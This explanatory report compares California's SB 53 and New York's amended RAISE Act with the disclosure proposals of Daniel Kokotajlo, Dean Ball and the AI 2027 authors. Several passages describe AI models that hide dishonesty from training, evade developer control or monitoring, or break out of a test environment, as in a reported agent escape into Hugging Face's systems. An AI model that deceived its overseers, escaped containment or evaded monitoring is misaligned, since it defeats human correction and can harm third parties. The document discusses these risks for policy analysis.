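# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act compared with the disclosure sought by the authors of AI 2027

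## What are the two laws, and why do people who expect AGI soon want more?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are the first two US state laws on catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish how they manage extreme risks, follow what they publish, and report certain accidents to a state office. Neither sets a safety standard that a model has to pass. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over a few years, want developers to disclose much more.

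### AGI, frontier models and short timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the definition in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. It describes AGI as a possible future AI that matches or beats people at "all or almost all cognitive tasks". They add that experts disagree about how to measure AGI, whether anyone can build it, and when. People with *short timelines* think it likely within a few years. Some experts think the danger from AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control is decades away, while others think that harm to whole societies could come within months.

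The systems in question are foundation models, which are general-purpose models that a developer trains on a broad range of data and can then adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of them. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. A developer can sell access to a model or use it in-house, for instance to write the code and run the experiments for its successor. People who expect AGI soon watch this internal use closely, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring AGI sooner. It is unclear how large the effect would be, and Bommasani and colleagues cite the international report's view that the uncertainty is significant.

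The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo had left his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI the year before, having lost confidence that the company would handle AGI responsibly. He wrote the scenario with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, a fictional American company automates its own AI research, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task, follows within about a year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since explained that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely when they wrote it, and that their median guesses were somewhat later. Secrecy matters a great deal in the story because the company uses its best models for research before it sells anything comparable. Customers, journalists and most of Congress therefore judge AI by products that lag months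 behind, while a small circle of executives and officials makes the decisions.

### How the laws came about

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, made the first serious attempt at a state law with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required specific controls, such as the ability to shut a model down, and prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models, according to *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The newsletter attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying, but the Center is not neutral, since its advocacy arm had co-sponsored the bill. In his veto message, Newsom objected that a rule aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which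 he signed a year later, also selects models by size.

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. The California Report came out on 17 June 2025 and backed no particular bill. It starts from the dilemma that rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities jump. Under the motto "trust but verify", it therefore favours rules that generate evidence: published information about models and safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, access for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful events. It cites the tobacco industry, where the suppression of independent research left consumers less able to make informed choices, and treats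 the energy industry's internal documents on climate change as a reason for independent assessment.

Wiener had already introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). On 9 July, three weeks after the report appeared, he expanded it into a transparency bill. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the new provisions to the working group's recommendations. The Legislature passed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law adopts the report's disclosure, whistleblower and incident-reporting ideas but does not require independent audits.

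New York began with a tougher bill. The Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law firm Cooley compares the successive texts in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The June 2025 version barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total. It also covered distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate a frontier model. It required yearly independent audits and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

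Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill's entire text with California's or else veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, negotiated a compromise with her. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would rewrite it in the new year, which New York calls a chapter amendment. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

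The amendment replaces the RAISE Act's original article with a new one, mostly in California's wording. It drops the deployment ban, the audits, the distillation clause and the section protecting employees who raise an alarm. It keeps New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and adds a requirement that large developers register with the state. Summaries of the RAISE Act from before 27 March 2026 describe the repealed text.

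### Whom the laws cover, and against what

The two laws now use the same thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any further training the developer does through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about a model when releasing it. Only large ones must meet the heavier requirements, which include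 publishing a safety framework.

People worried about secrecy have reason to object to the revenue test, because a company could raise billions from investors, train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and sell nothing, yet avoid the heavier duties until the year after its sales passed the threshold. Under California's law, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year from 1 January 2027 on whether the definitions still fit frontier models, but changing them would take a new act.

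Both laws turn on the phrase "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does more than 1 billion dollars of damage to property. The model must also have done one of these things in the incident:

- given expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
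- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed 900 million dollars' worth of property and injured nobody would not meet the definition. Commentary on these clauses needs checking against the statutes. Wiley's note, for example, qualifies the clause on evading control with language that S. 8828 applies only to one kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer.

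The definition of catastrophic risk addresses only some of the concerns of people who expect AGI soon. It covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a system that never leaves the company can pose a catastrophic risk as defined. But the harm has to come from one incident, and no clause mentions the automation of AI research. A developer whose models had taken over most of its research would meet the definition only if that created a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage by one of the listed routes.

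### Dates, enforcers and changes since October 2026

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's signature | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended text, 27 March 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Office that receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) |
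| Who sues over violations | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars for a first violation, 3 million for each later one |
| Territorial reach | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

New York's DFS office, officially the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has broad power to write rules, including further reporting requirements. Cooley notes that California gave its agency no similar power. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT has opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI cases, which will lead enforcement of the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General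 Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

Neither statute appears to have changed between the start of October and late November 2026. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California's legislative session closed on 31 August and that Newsom had until 30 September to sign bills, so there was no ordinary way to amend SB 53 that autumn. The Paypers, writing after October, still gave the law's reporting period as 15 days, as in the 2025 text. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide published after 17 November, gives the thresholds and deadlines of the March amendment.

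At the end of October, however, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731), a bill to expand New York's law. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would cover frontier developers that have spent more than 1 billion dollars on their models over three years, which would bring in rich companies with no product on sale. Those developers would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated. On 2 November, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, the bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee, and it needs the Legislature's approval and the governor's signature.

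### Why the comparison matters

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, mostly wants what the legislators want, which is for companies to disclose information. He published the first of his proposals with the policy analyst Dean Ball in October 2024. He and the legislators disagree about where the important events will happen and how much time there will be to react. Both laws require a developer to publish a report when it releases a model to outsiders. A large developer must also send the state its conclusions about the dangers of its internal use, but in a confidential summary, normally every three months.

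That timetable works if the models that matter are the ones companies release as products. AI 2027 forecasts that the decisive step, AI taking over AI research, will happen inside a company over a period of months, with models that nobody outside can use. If so, two or three quarterly summaries might cover the whole period, and the public might see none of them. Someone who expects AGI to be decades away may find the same timetable adequate.

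The forecasters can already point to an example of where the danger may arise. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of an internal testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The attack is much weaker evidence of how soon AGI will come.

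## What did the authors of AI 2027 ask companies to disclose?

No single document sets out what *AI 2027*'s authors want companies to disclose. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, has put his name to three proposals, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, each more demanding than the last. He wrote the first with Dean Ball, who was then at the Mercatus Center, had no part in *AI 2027* and has since joined OpenAI. He wrote the second alone. The third is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. Tremlett's *AI 2040* (2026) lists the scenario's authors as Brendan Halstead, Ryan Greenblatt and everyone who wrote *AI 2027* except Scott Alexander. Alexander still presented the plan to his readers as a wish list and a positive vision in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

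### Four measures that a critic of SB 1047 could accept

Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, and Ball was a prominent critic of it. The month after Newsom vetoed the bill, they published what they could agree on in TIME, as *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They reasoned that the public cannot decide whether to regulate AI without knowing what companies are building, and that the leading companies now rarely published their research. They thought a badly informed public might support harmful laws or fail to support necessary ones. They also worried about power, because a company could build a system of world-changing capability more or less in secret, and only its own staff and perhaps a few senior officials would know what it could do. They proposed four measures, each of which could be either a law or a voluntary commitment.

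Early notice of new capabilities is the measure that bears most directly on secrecy. When a company first observed that a model had a major new capability, it would tell the public, whether or not it planned to release the model. The company's own safety plan would determine what counted as major. Ball gave an example in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast interview with him and Kokotajlo. If Anthropic became convinced that a model had moved from level 2 to level 3 on the company's scale of AI safety levels, the public would learn that it had. The company would disclose only that the model had the capability and could keep its methods secret. It could stay anonymous if the federal government's AI Safety Institute made the announcement, but outsiders could probably guess which company it was, since Kokotajlo and Ball named only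 four at the leading edge.

The company would also write the plan that triggers the notice, and a vague plan would trigger few notices. Ball therefore treated publishing a safety plan as part of the measure. He said most of the leading developers had published one by then, but not all.

Kokotajlo and Ball also wanted every frontier developer to publish its training goal or *model specification*, a document stating the goals, principles and behaviour that a model is trained to have. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published such documents. Publication lets users tell whether odd behaviour is intended, researchers collect cases where it is not, and outsiders spot mistakes in the document itself. Kokotajlo and Ball gave most weight to the democratic argument that people deserve to know what principles guide systems their economy and government depend on.

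In the interview Kokotajlo illustrated this with Google's Gemini. Its system prompt, which is text the developer places ahead of whatever the user types, instructed it to put racially diverse people in pictures even when the user did not want them. He found that fairly funny in a chatbot but terrifying in an AGI that everybody consults, if only a few people in one company know its real instructions. A published specification would reveal what the developer intends without revealing the training method, but it would not show whether the training had worked.

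Kokotajlo and Ball wanted companies to publish *safety cases* for their internal models, with redactions to protect trade secrets. A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system will not cause catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve the safety cases, and scientists and the public could point out their flaws. Kokotajlo meant something looser than the formal safety cases of other industries, and he said that people had accused him of "safety washing" for using the term. He thought a paragraph explaining that the model was too weak to take over anything would be enough for GPT-4. For a much more capable system, the developer would have to describe experiments showing that the model was not merely pretending to share the developer's goals. He expected the standard to rise as people publicly raised worries and company researchers had to write answers. Ball had in mind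 a narrower document explaining why a particular model is consistent with the company's safety plan.

Their last measure, whistleblower protection, would give information to the government, not directly to the public. They started from the clauses in the final version of SB 1047, particularly those protecting employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks. Ball wanted employees to go privately to a body such as the Department of Justice, because they often could not prove a claim without revealing company secrets. Kokotajlo, who had signed the June 2024 "right to warn" letter from current and former AI company staff, liked the idea of an anonymous hotline. Ball called the measure essential because, without government audits, employees are the people who can report that a company has broken its published plan. Both men accepted that a company might push out likely whistleblowers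 first. Ball called the measure a bet that many of the 250 or so people who really matter at these companies have integrity.

They agreed on the four measures but disagreed about what should follow. Ball, who was wary of regulation, thought companies should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years while private evaluators, and perhaps something like insurance, developed around them. Kokotajlo wanted regulation that would move decisions about frontier AI from the companies to the government and the public, and he saw transparency as preparation for it. When the host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether outsiders should also inspect the training process, Kokotajlo agreed at once. Ball was open to inspection by private groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, but expected the government to do it badly.

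### Why Kokotajlo thinks secrecy is dangerous

In April 2025, Kokotajlo made his own argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's blog. He defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and thought there was a good chance that someone would build it by the end of the decade.

His argument starts from a guess that 3 to 9 months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when its developer announces it. He gave no data for the estimate, and evidence from outside the companies is thin. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the commentator Dave Kasten on one relevant case. Kasten said that Anthropic had released its model Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it. The public may have found out later than the government did.

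Kokotajlo expected the delay to grow as companies approached AGI, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and being shut down. Better security would confine knowledge of the latest systems to a few teams, and automated research would need fewer people. The delay would also hide more if progress sped up. In August 2026 he told Lawfare, a legal and policy outlet, that going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take a year or a few months, though he was very uncertain. If so, a nine-month delay could conceal most or all of the transition.

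Kokotajlo predicted that only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He thought even company leaders with bad intentions would include the White House, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would treat the whistleblower as a traitor. He expected few outside experts to be involved, since any of them could leak information.

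Kokotajlo then argued that such a group would probably fail at *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. He distinguished ordinary failures from those that lead a system to stop people noticing and fixing them. He expected a hurried, largely automated project to produce at least a few of the second kind, and a single one could be catastrophic if the system was more capable than people and had been given broad access. In the 2024 interview he had described how this might begin. Developers catch a model being dishonest and train it until they no longer detect any dishonesty, but they may have only taught it to hide the problem better. He did not want a few people with a stake in the answer to decide in secret whether the problem was fixed.

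He thought the most likely outcome was a misaligned superhuman system whose owners believed it was aligned. His numbers for this are not much use because a footnote gives seven probabilities for six categories, and they add up to 95 per cent.

The danger of concentrated power does not depend on that forecast. If alignment succeeded, the same few people would control an obedient superhuman system. Kokotajlo hoped they would share power, but they could tell the system to help them take over the government. He also described a more ordinary temptation, in which leaders who had made reckless decisions feared being put on trial and asked their AI how to avoid it. So a reader who thinks alignment will be easy could still want disclosure because of this danger.

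Both halves depend on a company being able to keep AGI secret. Kokotajlo acknowledged that secrecy could fail, for instance if a system had to learn from millions of customer interactions, but he thought it would be feasible if AGI came within a few years. His main evidence about behaviour under secrecy is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid the atomic bomb programme from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding. One wartime weapons project is a weak basis for predicting what commercial companies will do, although the incentives he lists are easy to recognise.

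### How he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo previously thought openness would be harmful. He reasoned that if companies announced their progress, rivals would race harder, and the winner would be whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI most aggressively to seize power. He hoped responsible people would reach AGI first.

By 2025 he believed the race was happening anyway and rivals were already going about as fast as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies had built, whether or not the American public did. He again cited the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than Congress did. He had also come to think that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse the power AGI would give them.

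He had also not distinguished between kinds of openness. Releasing a model's weights and code would put it within reach of terrorists. He now recommended a middle course, in which a company keeps the weights secure but tells the public what its latest systems can do, lets scientists study those systems, and opens its safety decisions to criticism.

The weakest part of the argument for disclosure is the claim that foreign rivals will know anyway. If the Chinese government knew little about American work, it might learn from public capability scores how far behind it was and where to look. Kokotajlo accepted that disclosure would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but he thought that company leaders and officials would exaggerate this harm and that the benefits outweighed it.

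### What the 2025 proposal added

Kokotajlo first asked that chief executives say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Companies would then make voluntary commitments, and governments would issue regulations or executive orders, to make the promise hard to break unnoticed.

He suggested that once a company's models reached certain scores on agreed benchmarks, it should maintain a public leaderboard of its best internal results on every important measure of capability. He left the benchmarks and scores blank, so a legislator would have to choose them. The leaderboard would disclose more than the 2024 notice, since it would show how capable unreleased models were and which company they belonged to. The company would still not have to explain how it had achieved those results.

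His next suggestion would let outsiders check some of this for themselves. The company would give at least ten thousand external researchers, such as academics, access to every model it was still using internally. They would work through an API, which lets people send requests to a model without obtaining its weights, and the company would monitor them heavily. They would use the access for alignment research and for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

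Kokotajlo also wanted each company to keep a public safety case up to date and invite comments on it. Employees could post their own opinions of it, including critical ones, without company vetting. In 2024 Ball had proposed, more generally, letting researchers share their views in a personal capacity if they revealed no intellectual property. Kokotajlo recommended the 2024 measures too, so his later requests add to them.

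Kokotajlo estimated that these measures would put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower into safety. Going from a few dozen people to ten thousand researchers would increase the headcount a few hundredfold, though many of them would presumably work on safety part-time. The same small group would still make the decisions, but many more people would be debating them, and the group would find it harder to use AGI against a society that knew what they had. He described the measures as his "current stab" at policy and said he was more confident in his diagnosis than in any particular set of recommendations.

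### The 2026 plan and its limits as a yardstick

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation in the form of a story. According to the announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario, but the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay it to 2040. They agree to slow down, and each needs to be sure that the other is complying.

Larsen, Kokotajlo and their co-authors compare four ways of handling research secrets under such a deal. They favour *total research transparency*, under which all new AI research and training would happen in data centres with inspectors from both countries. Nearly everything, including algorithms, code and experiments, would become public immediately. Anyone could pay for computing time there and run the same kinds of experiments as company researchers. The weights would remain secure, and ordinary customers' conversations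 would stay private in separate data centres. The last column of the table gives the share of new algorithms they expect to leak to outsiders, though they call these figures very rough guesses.

| Regime | What leaves the research site | New models? | Algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items | Yes | About 67% |
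| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, partly redacted; weights, sent to the centres that serve customers; the researchers themselves | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Weights only; researchers and auditors stay on site | Yes | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nothing, since large-scale AI research stops | No | No estimate |

More leakage helps anyone running a secret project in breach of the deal. The six authors accept this because they worry more about bad regulation, which they think is more likely when regulators must rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate. Publishing algorithms would also reduce the reward for racing to find better ones and make it harder for a developer to train hidden loyalties into a model. The authors expect the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the idea. They also warn that companies might avoid safety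 research whose results would embarrass them.

In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee who had spent months assessing loss-of-control risk at four leading companies described what the plan would change. METR had to justify each question in advance as relevant to misalignment, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, the companies decided what to redact, and for months only a tiny group within METR could discuss everything METR had learned. The writer would much prefer total transparency but expects something more limited, built on third-party audits.

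It would be unfair to judge a state law by this plan, because the plan relies on putting inspectors in Chinese data centres and controlling the supply of chips, and California can't do either. If the state made companies publish their algorithms without a deal with China, Chinese developers could use them and wouldn't have to disclose anything in return. The authors designed total transparency to verify a slowdown, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a slowdown.

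Kokotajlo now regrets part of this design. The scenario includes an "AI Transparency Act of 2027", and he told Lawfare that such incremental reforms were good but would not seriously change the picture, since the race would go on. He also said he would have preferred more serious domestic regulation before any deal with China, because agreement would be easier for a country that had already adopted a good version of the rules. The AI Futures Project has not worked out that version. Its *Plan A* lists a domestic-first plan as an open research question, along with whether filtered transparency might be easier to achieve politically.

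### A checklist for the two laws

The 2024 and 2025 proposals are a fairer basis for comparison because a company or a legislature could adopt them without a treaty. Neither includes a system for reporting accidents to the state, a duty to describe how a company protects its model weights, or an outside audit, although Kokotajlo supported outside inspection in the interview. A law that required any of these would go beyond what he and Ball wrote.

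Kokotajlo and Ball made requests 1 to 5 below together. Kokotajlo made requests 6 to 10 alone, and he made request 10 only in conversation.

1. Publish a safety plan that identifies which capabilities count as major.
2. Tell the public when a model in development first shows such a capability.
3. Publish the training goal or model specification.
4. Publish a safety case for internal as well as released models, with redactions where necessary.
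5. Protect employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks to the government.
6. Promise publicly not to train AGI in secret.
7. Keep a public leaderboard of the company's best internal scores.
8. Give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use.
9. Keep the safety case up to date, invite public comment, and let employees criticise it without company vetting.
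10. Let someone from outside the company inspect the training process.

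## What must developers publish under the two laws?

The two laws come closest to meeting Kokotajlo and Ball's first request, which was for a public safety plan that identifies which capabilities count as major. Each law requires two public documents. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a large one must include much more in its report.

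### The frontier AI framework

The California Legislature listed ten subjects for the framework, and the New York State Senate copied the list almost word for word. The company must describe how it:

1. incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applies mitigations, depending on what those assessments find;
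4. reviews the assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
5. uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updates the framework, and decides when it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protects unreleased model weights from tampering and theft;
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. governs itself so that all of this actually happens;
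10. manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The company must put the framework on its website, implement it and comply with it. Both legislatures found that the major developers already published such documents voluntarily, but thought the reporting was too inconsistent. The main change is that a state can now sue a company for breaking its own policy.

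The list specifies which subjects a developer must cover, but the developer decides what to say about them. Item 5, for example, requires a developer to describe how it approaches using outside assessors. On a plain reading, it could answer that it rarely uses them.

New York's wording is slightly stricter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The law firm Morrison Foerster treats the two requirements as identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and a company will probably write one framework for both states. The difference could still matter if an attorney general sued over a vague framework, since general principles are easier to defend as an approach than as a detailed account.

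Each developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change takes effect. Neither law defines "material" or requires anyone outside the company to approve the change.

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the third party will use it mainly to help develop or evaluate it. A model used only inside the company therefore does not require a report.

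Every frontier developer must publish its website address, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns danger, but a large developer must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its framework.

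The law requires a summary of the assessments that a company carried out under its own framework, so a company that promised few tests will have few to summarise. A developer may include this information in a system card, the document that leading companies already publish with a new model to describe its abilities and the tests they ran. A company that already publishes thorough system cards has little more to do, but it can no longer stop publishing them. California encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures, and New York left this provision out.

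### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact either document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Kokotajlo and Ball also accepted redactions for trade secrets. The weakness is that the company decides what to redact, and neither law expressly gives officials the right to read the full version on request.

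No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban does not mention particular kinds of document, so it appears to cover blog posts and interviews as well as required documents such as transparency reports. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

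Both laws set civil penalties for the same four violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that publishes no transparency report, or lies about its model, breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under either of these provisions. The amounts are also small, since one million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that only just qualifies as large. However, neither law explains how to count violations, so a company that ignored its framework for months across several models might owe much more than a single maximum penalty. Bad publicity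 and the cost of a lawsuit probably matter more to these companies than the fine.

### What New York adds

New York's main addition is registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even partly, unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the DFS office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contact people. A private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 per cent. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important facts change.

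The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a valid statement and collect any unpaid fees. The filing requirement is the only provision in either law that bars a company from developing or running a model, and a company meets it by filing a form and paying a fee.

New York's rulemaking power may prove more important. If the DFS office decides that more disclosure would help safety and transparency, it can consider requiring it, such as information after a critical incident or frameworks sent directly to the office. Such rules would let New York ask for more detail without waiting for the Legislature. California considered a narrower power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the Attorney General write rules on the law's definitions, but the final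 version left only the Department of Technology's yearly advice to lawmakers. New York's power is still mainly to demand information, and the clause doesn't mention safety standards.

### Neither law sets a minimum level of safety

A developer can comply with both laws by describing weak precautions honestly and then taking them. For example, a company's framework could allow it to release a model past its highest danger threshold whenever the chief executive judged the benefits to be worth it. The company would have to explain its thresholds and mitigations, publish the results, and avoid misleading anyone, but if it did, neither statute would clearly forbid the release.

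California lawmakers knew that SB 53 was limited. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill a "very light-touch approach". The Legislature's findings state that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but the law imposes no general duty to take it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes Governor Newsom as admitting that the bill "does a little, not enough".

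New York's original bill did set a minimum. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text the Legislature passed in June 2025, banned unreasonably risky deployments and required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. It defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. Gounardes (2025), the bill's Senate sponsor, compared the safeguards to seat belts and airbags.

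| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safeguards | Appropriate ones, before deployment | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Published summaries |
| Officials' access to the full safety document | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No express right |
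| False statements | Ban covers knowing falsehoods and omissions in or about required documents | Ban covers statements about catastrophic risk generally, with a good-faith defence |
| Attorney General's remedies | Penalties of up to 10 million dollars, then 30 million; court orders | Penalties of up to 1 million dollars (3 million for repeats in New York) |

The June text required developers to review their own safety protocols every year. It did not require independent audits, although some accounts say it did. Its central ban, on deployments that posed an unreasonable risk, would have been hard to apply because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk and no accepted method exists for measuring one. Companies would have judged the risk first, as they do now, but the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement and asked a court to stop the deployment. Under the amended act,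 the Attorney General has to show that the company broke its own rules, misled people or failed to file something.

### How specific are the published frameworks?

Anthropic published its SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control, and it sorts models' capabilities into tiers for these risks.

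OpenAI (2026) announced its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. The framework serves both California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it shows how precise a company can choose to be. It describes three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It reaches the middle tier for weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021.

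Those descriptions are useful because an outsider could argue about whether a particular model fits them, but they include no test scores. OpenAI says it has decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a tier. The tiers do not give those scores, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Since OpenAI decides what is acceptable, the promise would be difficult to enforce except in an extreme case.

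The tiers for loss of control are the least settled, and they matter most to people who expect advanced AI soon. The top tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can evade human control in ways that monitoring doesn't reliably detect. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself, and warns that they may change substantially. That may be honest, because nobody has a well-tested way to measure such abilities, but it gives the Attorney General little to enforce. New York's requirement for detail might make such descriptions easier to challenge, although an accurate account of an unfinished method could also satisfy it.

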